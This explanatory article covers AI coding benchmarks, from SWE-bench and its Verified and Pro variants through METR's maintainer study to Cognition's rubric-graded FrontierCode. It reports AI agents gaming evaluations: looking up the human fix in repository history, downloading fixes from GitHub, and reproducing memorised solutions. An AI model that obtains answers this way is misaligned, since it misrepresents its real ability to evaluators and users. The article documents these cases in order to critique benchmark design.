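# The first FrontierCode leaderboard, led by Claude Opus 4.8

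## How coding models were ranked before FrontierCode

On 8 June 2026 the software company Cognition published FrontierCode, a benchmark for AI models that write code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 4.7% (Lu, Pan et al., *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026).

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed way of marking the answers, for comparing models. The best-known coding benchmarks before FrontierCode marked a model's code by running tests on it. Cognition wanted FrontierCode to apply a stricter standard, which was whether the people in charge of a software project would accept the code. The scores are low partly because of that standard and partly because the 50 tasks are the hardest in a set of 150.

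Cognition is best known for Devin, a coding agent, meaning a program that takes a description of a task and then plans, writes and debugs the code largely on its own. Devin runs on a mix of Cognition's own models and models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Cognition just raised $1 billion at a $26 billion valuation*, so the company was ranking two of its suppliers. In Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026), published twelve days before the benchmark, the company describes itself as an "agent lab" that works with all the big model makers. It had also released a model of its own that spring, SWE-1.6. (SWE stands for software engineering. The model has no connection with SWE-bench, the older benchmark described below.)

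### Issues, patches and pull requests

The vocabulary of these benchmarks comes from how open-source projects handle changes, and an invented example covers most of it. Larder is a small free program that scales recipes. Its code sits in a *repository*, a shared folder that also keeps the history of every change. When a user halves a cake recipe that needs one egg, Larder gives zero eggs. She opens an *issue*, a public note on the project's page describing the problem.

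A volunteer reads the issue, searches the code and finds a line that throws away everything after the decimal point. He replaces it:

```diff
- return int(amount * factor)
+ return round(amount * factor, 2)
```

This change, which removes one line and adds another, is a *patch*. Real patches can run to hundreds of lines across many files. The volunteer doesn't have permission to change Larder himself, so he submits the patch as a *pull request* (PR), a proposed change for someone else to review. He includes a *unit test*, a few lines of code that call the function and check that half of 1 comes out as 0.5.

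The reviewer is Larder's *maintainer*, the person who decides which changes enter the project. She might object, for example, that the fix should use Larder's existing rounding function, as the rest of the code does. Once she is satisfied, she *merges* the PR, and the patch becomes part of Larder.

Suppose the volunteer had also reformatted two hundred lines in an unrelated file. The PR would still fix the egg bug and pass every test, but many maintainers would send it back. A patch is *mergeable* if it is good enough for the maintainer to accept, and passing the tests is only part of that.

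### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned this routine into something a computer can mark. If the egg bug were one of their tasks, a run would go roughly like this:

1. The benchmark's software sets up a copy of Larder as it stood just before the volunteer's fix.
2. The model gets that code and the text of the issue. It sees neither the volunteer's fix nor the tests that came with it.
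3. The model edits the code, and its edits become a patch.
4. The grading program applies the patch and runs two groups of hidden tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests come from the volunteer's PR; they fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. The "pass-to-pass" tests worked before the fix and must still work after it, which catches a patch that repairs the eggs and breaks the flour.
5. If every test passes, the task counts as resolved. A single failure means no credit. The model's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

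Grading therefore depends only on what the code does when it runs. The two hundred reformatted lines would cost a model nothing.

The method needs hardly any human labour, because the projects have already supplied both the problems and the tests to check a solution. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests with and without each human fix, and discarded any case where no test went from failing to passing, or where the software would not install or run. That left 2,294 tasks. The average issue is 195 words long and the average codebase has 438,000 lines, but the average human fix changes only about 33 lines, so much of the difficulty is in finding the right place to edit. The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, resolved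 1.96% of the tasks.

This construction has a weakness, because contributors write tests to check one particular change, not to judge every other possible solution fairly. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue reported that the code ignored a setting named "copy". The hidden test required a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers had settled on while discussing the PR. A model given only the issue had almost no chance of guessing that wording.

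### Verified and Pro

Two later sets tried to repair this, and by 2026 they were the ones that people usually meant when they quoted a SWE-bench score.

| | SWE-bench | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Built by | university researchers | OpenAI, with the SWE-bench researchers | Scale AI, a data company |
| Tasks | 2,294 | 500 | 1,865, of which 731 are public |
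| Repositories | 12 | 12 | 41 |
| Languages | Python | Python | Python, Go, JavaScript, TypeScript |

SWE-bench Verified is a filtered version of SWE-bench. OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three people assigned to each. They scored each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue described the problem well enough and on whether the hidden tests would reject valid solutions. A score of 2 or higher from one reviewer on either question was enough to remove a task. This deliberately strict filter removed 68.3% of the tasks, and the 500 tasks in Verified come from the remainder.

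GPT-4o's best score more than doubled as a result, from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on Verified. Verified leans towards easy tasks, with 196 fixes that would take an experienced developer less than 15 minutes and only 45 that would take more than an hour. But scores also rose when OpenAI compared tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so the easier mix doesn't fully explain the increase. The rise within those groups is consistent with many of the discarded tasks having been close to impossible.

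SWE-bench Pro used new repositories. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) makes two criticisms of Verified. Many of its tasks were trivial, with 161 of the 500 needing a change of only one or two lines. Its repositories were also so popular that models had probably seen the code and the fixes during training, a problem known as contamination.

For difficulty, they left out small edits altogether. The average human fix in Pro has 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. Against contamination they split the tasks into three sets:

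- 731 public tasks from 11 repositories, which anyone can download and which most published Pro scores refer to
- 858 tasks from 12 other open-source repositories, which Scale AI holds back so that it can later check whether models have been tuned to the public ones
- 276 tasks from the private code of 18 startups

All the open-source repositories in Pro have copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share that software on the same terms. Deng and colleagues reasoned that AI companies would avoid training on such code. The licences can at most discourage such training, since the code is still on the open web.

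Pro also changed what the model is given to read. Its tasks start from pairs of consecutive commits (saved steps in a repository's history), where the later commit fixed a bug or added a feature. People then wrote a problem statement and a list of requirements for each task, and where necessary they named the functions that the hidden tests would call. One task is to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, the Internet Archive's catalogue of books. Its requirements include the name of a function that the model has to write and the file where it belongs.

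When Deng and colleagues removed this extra text and left only the problem statement, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attributed the drop to hidden tests rejecting valid solutions that used different names. Some of the drop may also have occurred because a vaguer task is harder, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes. Either way, making the tests fair required a much more detailed brief than most people write when they report a bug.

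The repairs were incomplete. OpenAI later found faulty tests in Verified as well, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's public tasks are broken. Both benchmarks still counted a patch as successful if it passed the tests. Deng and colleagues named this as a limitation of their own work and hoped for improvements including rubrics and assessments of code quality, which is roughly the approach Cognition took.

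### Why a score belongs to more than a model

A language model on its own only produces text. To open a file or run a test, it needs a *harness* (many authors say "scaffold"), a program that passes the model's requests to a computer and returns the results. On the egg bug, the harness would send the model the issue and a list of available tools. The model might reply with a command to search the code for the word "amount", and the harness would run the search and send back the matching lines. The exchange would continue until the model indicated that the job was finished. Claude Code is Anthropic's harness and Codex is OpenAI's. Anthropic's engineers point out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

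For the first SWE-bench results, in 2023, Jimenez and colleagues used a simple search program to pick files that looked relevant, pasted them into the prompt, and had the model write the patch straight away. In one typical setting, the search missed every file that mattered in almost half the tasks. Better harnesses soon raised scores. On Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early setup of this kind and 28.3% with a later harness, CodeR.

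The gap has since narrowed but not closed. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, ran several OpenAI models on Pro's public tasks in two harnesses, Codex and Terminus-2, the second of which offers only a command line. In CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5.4 scores 50.5% in Terminus-2 and 54.7% in Codex, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scores 38.3% and 50.7%. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest of the family, scores about a point below mini in Terminus-2 and about a point above it in Codex. Differences this small are weak evidence of which model is better, but they show how easily a change of harness can reorder models with similar scores.

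Scores also depend on the setup around the harness. CAIS found that agents with unrestricted use of the command line could look up the human fix in the repository's history or download the corrected code from the internet. It had to hide the history and block GitHub to get meaningful scores.

The SWE-bench team keeps a full Verified leaderboard that is open to any system, and a "bash only" view in which every model runs in the same minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent. The bash-only view is the better guide to the models themselves, but it may underrate a model that performs best in its maker's own harness, which is where many customers will use it.

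A score also comes with a *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before and while it acts. More effort means more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that companies charge for) and usually a longer wait. The levels for Anthropic's models run from low to max. Opus 4.8 uses "high" by default, and Anthropic recommends the next level up, "extra", for difficult tasks. Other companies have their own scales, so "high" may not mean the same amount of computation for models from different companies.

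For FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at every effort level it offered and reported the average from the best-scoring level. The models worked in harnesses such as Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent and Devin, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which covers the later revision of the benchmark and records the harness and effort level for each result. The 13.4% is therefore Opus 4.8's average score in a particular harness, at its best-scoring effort level.

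## Early 2026: two studies question SWE-bench scores

By early 2026 the best models were solving about four in five tasks on SWE-bench Verified, and progress had slowed. In February OpenAI reviewed tasks that its o3 model kept failing and found that many of the tests were at fault. In March METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, showed maintainers patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and estimated that the maintainers would have rejected about half.

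### OpenAI's audit of Verified

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026). To find out whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures, OpenAI examined the 138 of 500 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problems they flagged.

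OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4%). It chose those 138 because they were hard, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, the 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, so a model that solved every other task would score 83.6%. The leading models were already close to that score, which is the most they could fairly get.

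In 49 of the tasks the tests were *too narrow*, meaning that they required details of one particular solution. In one case, a user of the Python tool pylint wanted its diagram generator to read type hints, the notes programmers add to show what kind of data a variable holds. The human fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name but the issue never mentions. A model that solved the problem without a function of that name would fail before the tests checked what its code did.

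Another 26 tasks had tests that were *too wide*, meaning they checked behavior the task description didn't mention. For example, a PR to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs in one function. Its tests covered all three, but the task description came from only one of the bug reports. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had assorted problems.

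Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models to compare the descriptions of all 500 tasks with their tests. They flagged the 117 tasks (23%) for which both models predicted that some reasonable, correct fix would fail. They then had a model loosen the tests on those tasks, and 61% of the 2,186 previously failed patches they regraded passed. Loosening a test can also let bad patches through, so they also had tests loosened on tasks that neither model had flagged. There, 29% of the failed patches passed. The higher pass rate on flagged tasks suggests that the original tests had rejected many good patches.

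### How OpenAI showed that models had seen the answers

Faulty tests like these lower scores, but OpenAI also found contamination, which raises them. The company became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One task, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django introduced a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

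To look for this more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every Verified task. GPT-5 could see the human fix and the tests, and it had 15 turns to get details out of each model. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away.

All three models could reproduce the human fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a programmer's comment from the changed code. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers.

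OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks each model had memorised, so we can't tell how much of an 80% score came from memorisation. Memorisation is especially useful when a test is too narrow, because a model that has memorised the human fix can reproduce the function name that the issue leaves out. OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting Verified scores and asked other developers to stop too.

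OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same questioning had revealed fewer and milder cases of memorisation on that benchmark, and no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory.

### The same faults in SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI's recommendation lasted less than five months. The day after OpenAI made it, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, described an audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks. The audit relied on Claude's analysis of individual tasks, and a common complaint was that the tests barely checked the feature. One task is to let people register on NodeBB, a program for running forums, with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. Another task's tests came from a commit with a bug, so a correct patch would fail them.

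In May a startup called Datacurve checked 30 random Pro tasks while launching a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times on each task, then had a language model judge whether the patches solved the problem, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. The judge's verdicts differed from the results of Pro's tests on about a third of the runs. The tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. Datacurve had a commercial reason to find fault with Pro, and no human reviewed the verdicts, but the results point in the same direction as OpenAI's earlier findings on Verified.

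Datacurve also reported that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had looked up the human fix in the repository's history in more than 12% of the Pro runs it reviewed, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, dropped Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models were copying fixes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

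OpenAI's own audit of Pro followed on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI reviewed those in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken. A separate review, in which five engineers looked at each task, found 249 broken. The estimate of about 30% lies between the two results. It could be too low, because neither review covered tasks that the filter had passed.

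In one of the broken tasks, from Open Library, the description specifies a single space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and named no replacement. It called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. Cognition had published FrontierCode, an attempt at such a benchmark, a month earlier.

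Scale AI released a revised version of Pro in October. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and removed 89. Together these make up 66% of the set, but that doesn't mean 66% of the tasks had been giving wrong results, because for 223 of them the only specific change was to the grading files, for example so that the grader ran only the relevant tests. A better comparison with OpenAI's figure is 141, the number of tasks whose main fault was a test that required something the instructions never mentioned.

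Copying was also a large problem. During the revision, one leading model copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When Dan and colleagues blocked the site, it still solved only 237 of those. With outside network access cut off, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the cleaned set of 642 tasks, so the set can do little to distinguish the best models.

### METR asks the maintainers

These audits all examined whether the tests could distinguish working code from broken code. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, published on 10 March 2026, measures how often maintainers would merge patches that pass those tests.

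METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in Verified. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx (which generates documentation) and one on pytest (which runs tests). They reviewed 296 patches that AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of the patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to see whether the tests rejected good patches.

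The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable. To make allowances for the models, METR removed leftover debugging files, and it asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests because nobody had told the models to write proper ones.

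Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human fixes. The projects had merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR treated 68% as the best any author could expect under this kind of review and scaled the models' results to match.

Suppose a model passes the tests on 60 of 100 tasks, and maintainers accept 24 of those 60 patches. Its raw merge rate is 24%, 36 points below its test score. The scaling divides that rate by 0.68, which raises it to about 35% and narrows the gap to about 25 points. The actual average gaps in METR's study were similar, at 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. METR's main finding, that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass, includes the adjustment. Before the adjustment, maintainers accepted only a third to a half of the passing patches.

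The maintainers could give three main reasons for turning a patch down:

- poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's standards
- damage to other parts of the program
- failure to fix the problem in the first place

The last two are ordinary bugs that the tests had missed, so the gap isn't only a matter of taste. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

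To check whether the maintainers were being too strict, METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human fixes met roughly that standard. The models' scores were still around half of their scores on the tests.

One of METR's results seems to clash with OpenAI's audit. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, and checked this with 31 failed patches covering 27 issues. The maintainers found a patch that the tests had wrongly rejected for only one issue, whereas OpenAI had found faulty tests in most of the tasks it examined. But METR's sample was small, and OpenAI had deliberately picked tasks that a strong model kept failing. OpenAI's reviewers also judged whether a patch worked, which is an easier standard than whether to merge it. A patch that fails a narrow test may work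 and still not be good enough for a maintainer.

### What METR's study can't settle

Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise and resubmit a PR after review comments. Many of the code-quality complaints look like problems a model could have fixed if someone had pointed them out. METR acknowledges this and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. It expects that better prompting would solve many of the problems.

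The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, more than eight months before Cognition ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first on FrontierCode. The study therefore doesn't show what share of Opus 4.8's passing patches a maintainer would merge.

It is also weak evidence about the speed of progress. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but with only five models the estimate is very uncertain, and METR gives it little weight. The LessWrong post *Are LLMs not getting better?* interpreted the merge rates as showing no improvement in programming for over a year, but five models and 95 tasks are too few to support that conclusion.

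Finally, the review differed somewhat from ordinary code review. The issues were old, the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the human fixes. If they did, the 68% would be too high and the true gap between people and models smaller than METR's figures suggest.

### Where the "over half" claim comes from

The claim that more than half of SWE-bench outputs are unmergeable comes from METR's study, though it is sometimes attributed to FrontierCode. In the FrontierCode launch post, Lu and colleagues cited METR's experiments as a reason for building a new benchmark, but they gave no percentage and wrote only that high-scoring models "often" produce patches that maintainers wouldn't accept. They also applied the finding to "these benchmarks" after naming both Verified and Pro, although METR had tested only Verified.

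"More than half" matches METR's raw figures, while the adjusted result is "roughly half". Both cover only patches that had already passed the tests, so they exclude the patches that failed.

FrontierCode did not measure any of this. Its scores come from different tasks, for which maintainers had written down in advance what they would accept. Cognition compared how often its grader and those of other benchmarks make mistakes, but it did not have maintainers review SWE-bench patches and decide whether they would merge them.

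## How FrontierCode graded a patch in June 2026

For each FrontierCode task, a maintainer of the project wrote a *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria for grading a patch. Some criteria are hidden tests like SWE-bench's. Others cover what a reviewer would check when reading the code, such as whether the patch changes unrelated files.

The June release contains 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. Lu and colleagues worked with more than 20 developers who maintain such projects, including Mattermost, a chat program, and Celery, which runs background jobs for Python programs. The developers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or at least 6,000 hours in total. FrontierCode is named after FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, according to the newsletter Latent Space, whose writer was involved in the project.

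The maintainers picked the tasks by hand. SWE-bench takes each task from a single merged PR, but a FrontierCode task can come from a series of PRs or from a freeform request. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that the reference solution differs from the original PR in 60% of the tasks. Some of those differences may come from combining several PRs and others from faults that reviewers found in the merged code, but the figure doesn't separate the two.

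The first part of each prompt describes the task and is about a third as long as SWE-bench Pro's descriptions. The second gives the project's rules for testing, formatting and style, like those many projects keep in an AGENTS.md file for coding agents. Lu and colleagues wanted the model to have the same information as a human contributor and to work out the maintainer's intentions from it. But a human contributor can ask the maintainer a question, while the model works on its own, as Epoch AI notes.

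Cognition tried to make the tasks hard through the rubrics rather than the amount of code. The patches are smaller than those in DeepSWE, Datacurve's rival benchmark, but the tasks are harder for models. The set also covers 12 programming languages, compared with four in Pro.

### Six ways to check a patch

Suppose the maintainer of Larder, the invented recipe program, wrote a rubric for the egg bug using all six of FrontierCode's grading methods. LLM stands for large language model.

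| What the method checks | How it works | A patch to Larder would fail if |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the code works | The grader adds hidden tests to the repository and runs them | half of 1 egg still came out as 0 |
| Whether the code works, on tasks with many possible solutions | An LLM adapts the hidden tests to fit the patch, then the grader runs them | the adapted tests still got 0 |
| Whether the project still builds, keeps its old features and meets its formatting rules | The grader runs a shell command | the command reported an error |
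| Whether the model wrote useful tests | The grader runs the model's tests on the old, unfixed code, where they must fail | the model's test passed with the bug still there |
| Scope | The grader compares the patch with limits on its size and location | it also reformatted 200 lines in an unrelated file |
| Code quality | An LLM reads the patch and scores it against a written criterion | it ignored Larder's existing rounding function |

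FrontierCode grades the tests that a model writes, which have no effect on its score on SWE-bench. In a check that Cognition calls "reverse-classical", it runs those tests on the old code, where they should fail. Suppose the model's test for the egg bug halves a recipe that needs two eggs. Larder's old code gets that right, because half of 2 is a whole number, so the test passes and would not have caught the bug. The check detects this automatically, without using an LLM to judge the test.

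The check is weaker when the task is to add something new. If a model writes a function called `convert_to_grams` and a test that calls it, the test fails on the old code because the function doesn't exist there. It would fail even if it didn't check the function's output, so the maintainer would need another criterion to catch such a test.

Hidden tests can fail a reasonable patch because its names or wording differ from what they expect, and short prompts make this problem worse. Unlike SWE-bench Pro's instructions, a short description may not name the functions that the hidden tests call. A model might reasonably put the egg fix in a function called `scale_amount` when the hidden test calls `scale`. Cognition built a tool called mutagent that uses an LLM to edit the test, or the program itself, until the names and wording match. The test then runs as usual.

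The result depends on how the LLM edits the test, although the LLM doesn't grade the patch itself. If it changed what the test required as well as the names, a faulty patch could pass.

To check a patch's scope, a maintainer can list the files that it may change, must not change or must delete. The maintainer can also cap the number of changed lines, the number of files or how much the code grows. Where a count isn't enough, an LLM can check that the changes stay inside a particular part of a file, such as one function.

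Readability and fit with the project's design are harder to check with a fixed rule, so an LLM scores the patch on them, and the patch passes if its score reaches a threshold. One person who worked on FrontierCode estimated that an LLM judges about 60% of the benchmark's roughly 3,000 criteria.

### Blockers and the score

The maintainer marks each criterion as a *blocker* or a non-blocker. A blocker is something the maintainer would insist on before merging. It can concern whether the code works, how fast it runs or the scope of the patch. Non-blockers cover qualities such as style and readability that wouldn't necessarily stop a merge.

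A patch passes if it meets every blocker. Its score also counts the non-blockers:

```text
If the patch fails any blocker:
    score = 0

Otherwise:
    score = weight of the criteria it meets / weight of all the criteria
```

Suppose the criteria for the egg bug have a total weight of 10. A patch that meets all the blockers but misses non-blockers with a weight of 2 scores 8/10, or 0.8.

Suppose a model attempts the task five times. Two patches score 0.8 and 0.9, and the other three each fail a blocker. The model's pass rate is 2/5, or 40%. Its score on the task is (0.8 + 0.9 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.34, or 34%. The model's benchmark score is the average of its scores on all the tasks.

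A passing patch earns at most 1 and a failing patch earns 0, so the score can't be higher than the pass rate. Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%, so its pass rate, the share of its patches that met the maintainers' requirements, was at least 13.4% at the same effort level. Dividing the score by the pass rate gives the average score of the passing patches, which is 0.85 in the example.

A patch's score depends heavily on which criteria the maintainer makes blockers. A patch that meets every criterion except one, which carries 5% of the weight, scores 0.95 if that criterion is a non-blocker and 0 if it is a blocker. A patch that doesn't work at all also scores 0, so a score of 0 doesn't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure.

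As in METR's study, the model gets no chance to revise its patch after an objection.

### A working patch that scores zero

Lu and colleagues describe in detail one task from jsonschema, a C++ program for checking the structure of data files. The program prints warnings from various places in its code, and the maintainer wants all of them to go through one new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. The function must add the prefix "warning:" and print to standard error, a channel that programs use for messages about problems. It must do this whether or not the user has asked for detailed output.

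The description is only about 50 words long, but it gives the function's name, its return type and the file where it belongs. The rest of the prompt covers the project's rules, including a request to add tests unless existing ones already cover the change.

Some of the warnings run to several lines, and one blocker requires the whole message to go through the new function. With an invented message, that looks like this:

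```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This recipe has no title.\n"
              << "Larder will use the file name.\n";
```

Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line only and printed the rest directly:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This recipe has no title.\n";
std::cerr << "Larder will use the file name.\n";
```

`std::cerr` is the C++ name for standard error, and `<<` sends text to it. `LOG_WARNING()` also prints to standard error, so users see the same warning from both versions. Both would pass a test that compares the program's output, but on FrontierCode the second version fails a blocker and scores zero.

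Lu and colleagues object that Opus 4.8's patch assumes `LOG_WARNING()` and `std::cerr` will always print to the same place. If the maintainer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a log file, the whole warning moves to the file in the first version, but only the first line moves in Opus 4.8's version, and the second still appears on the screen. The maintainer would then have to find and repair every warning written that way. FrontierCode's standard thus includes how easy the code will be to change later, even if everything the user sees today is correct.

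This blocker could reasonably be called a matter of taste. The maintainer's task description requires warnings to go to standard error *always*, and Opus 4.8 relied on that. The description doesn't mention multi-line warnings. The fix is also trivial, and many maintainers would ask for it in a comment or merge the patch and make the fix themselves. Maintainers disagree about such things, as they did over the human fixes in METR's study.

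The best argument for the blocker is that the maintainer asked for a single function to handle all the warnings, and a patch that prints half of a warning some other way hasn't quite done that. A programmer who understood the function's purpose would probably have used it for the whole message. The objection is therefore fair to raise in review and is more than a preference about layout, but it is harder to justify giving the patch the same score as one that doesn't compile.

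The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) makes the broader objection that the benchmark measures whether these particular maintainers would merge a patch into their own projects, and that other maintainers would choose different blockers and weights. Open source also works this way, since a contributor has to satisfy whoever runs the project. The objection matters more for a company trying to predict how a model will do on its own code, where the reviewers may care about other things.

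Lu and colleagues don't break down the failures by type. If most of the zeros came from code that didn't work, disputes over blockers like this one would make little difference to the results. If many came from design preferences, the low scores would be weaker evidence that the models can't solve the problems.

### How Cognition checked the rubrics

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that rubrics are subjective and describe a long process for improving them. First, the maintainer wrote down the reason for each criterion. The researchers preferred ordinary tests for anything a test could check and kept LLM grading for qualities such as readability.

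The maintainer then played a lazy or dishonest programmer, writing a deliberately wrong or incomplete patch and trying to get a passing score with it. For the egg bug, such a patch might return 0.5 for half of 1 but leave every other fraction broken. If the grader accepted it, that would be a *false positive*, and the maintainer would need to add a test with different numbers. Cognition also asked Devin to look for ways to cheat.

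The maintainer wrote a good patch that differed from the reference solution to find the opposite mistake, a *false negative*. A valid alternative for Larder might store amounts as fractions, with half an egg as 1/2 instead of 0.5. If the grader rejected such a patch, the rubric was too rigid.

Next the maintainer wrote four solutions intended to get different scores between 0 and 100%. A weighted rubric can give two working patches different scores, so someone has to check that the better one scores higher. SWE-bench doesn't need this step, because its tests only pass or fail a patch.

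Each contributor then went through the task over several rounds with the experienced leader of their group. A Cognition researcher did the final review with both of them. For a random selection of tasks, researchers also solved the problem themselves to check that the instructions were clear and the grading was fair. Reviewers could send a task back at any point, and most tasks went through several revisions.

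This is far more checking than SWE-bench's tests received, but it was probably better at finding false positives than false negatives. Devin helped look for ways to cheat, whereas finding good patches that the grader would reject was mainly left to the maintainer who had written the rubric. Someone who can think of only one or two sensible designs may not notice that the rubric excludes a third. The researchers who solved tasks themselves could have caught some of these cases, but they covered only a sample of the tasks.

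Lu and colleagues also write that a maintainer would approve any PR that meets the criteria. The obvious test would be to repeat METR's experiment with a mixture of patches that passed and failed the rubric, but they don't report doing this. Until someone does, "mergeable" on FrontierCode means that a patch met criteria written in advance, and a maintainer who read the patch might decide differently.

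Outside researchers couldn't easily check the rubrics either, because Cognition kept the tasks private to prevent models from training on them. This protects against the memorisation that OpenAI found on SWE-bench Verified. But The Context points out that a benchmark built on subjective judgment especially needs outside review. Independent auditors could find faults in SWE-bench Pro's public tasks because anyone could download them.

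### What "81%" refers to

Cognition's main evidence that its grader is accurate is an 81% figure that Lu and colleagues describe in two ways. At the start of the launch post, they write that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro. Later, they write that it makes 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks", counting both false positives and false negatives as misclassifications. Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, wrote on X that FrontierCode has "~80% fewer false positives", but didn't name the benchmark he was comparing it with.

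The calculation below uses Datacurve's error rates for SWE-bench Pro to show how much the wording matters. It is only an illustration, because Cognition may have measured different rates.

| | Wrong patch accepted | Correct patch rejected | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, according to Datacurve | 8.5% | 24% | 32.5% |
| 81% fewer false positives, with false negatives unchanged | 1.6% | 24% | 25.6% |
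| 81% fewer errors of both kinds | 1.6% | 4.6% | 6.2% |

If the claim covers only false positives, the grader could still be wrong in about one run in four. If it covers both false positives and false negatives, the grader would be wrong in about one run in sixteen.

Cognition's comparison also depends on which benchmarks it means by "other leading benchmarks". Datacurve reported error rates of 0.3% and 1.1% for its own DeepSWE, according to VentureBeat. To make 81% fewer errors than DeepSWE, FrontierCode would need a combined error rate below 0.3%. Both companies had an interest in reporting low error rates for their own benchmarks.

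Lu and colleagues chart the error rates by benchmark and say the 81% comes from an analysis of agent trajectories, the records of what the models did during their runs. They don't say how many runs they analysed or who decided whether each patch was good or bad. The second omission matters because counting a grader's mistakes requires a separate judgment of the right answer.

FrontierCode's score of zero for the `LOG_WARNING()` patch is a false negative if a correct patch is one that works, but it may be right if a correct patch is one that the maintainer would merge. SWE-bench Pro would do badly under the second definition, because its tests were never designed to check whether a maintainer would merge the code. The size of Cognition's improvement could therefore depend a good deal on which definition Cognition used.

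A strict benchmark can also have a low false positive rate because it accepts few patches. Suppose that, out of 100 patches, one benchmark accepts 50, 5 of which are bad, and another accepts 10, 1 of which is bad. False positives fall by 80%, from 5% of all patches to 1%, but one in ten accepted patches is bad in both cases. To rule this out, Cognition would need to publish how many patches each benchmark accepted and how many of those were bad.

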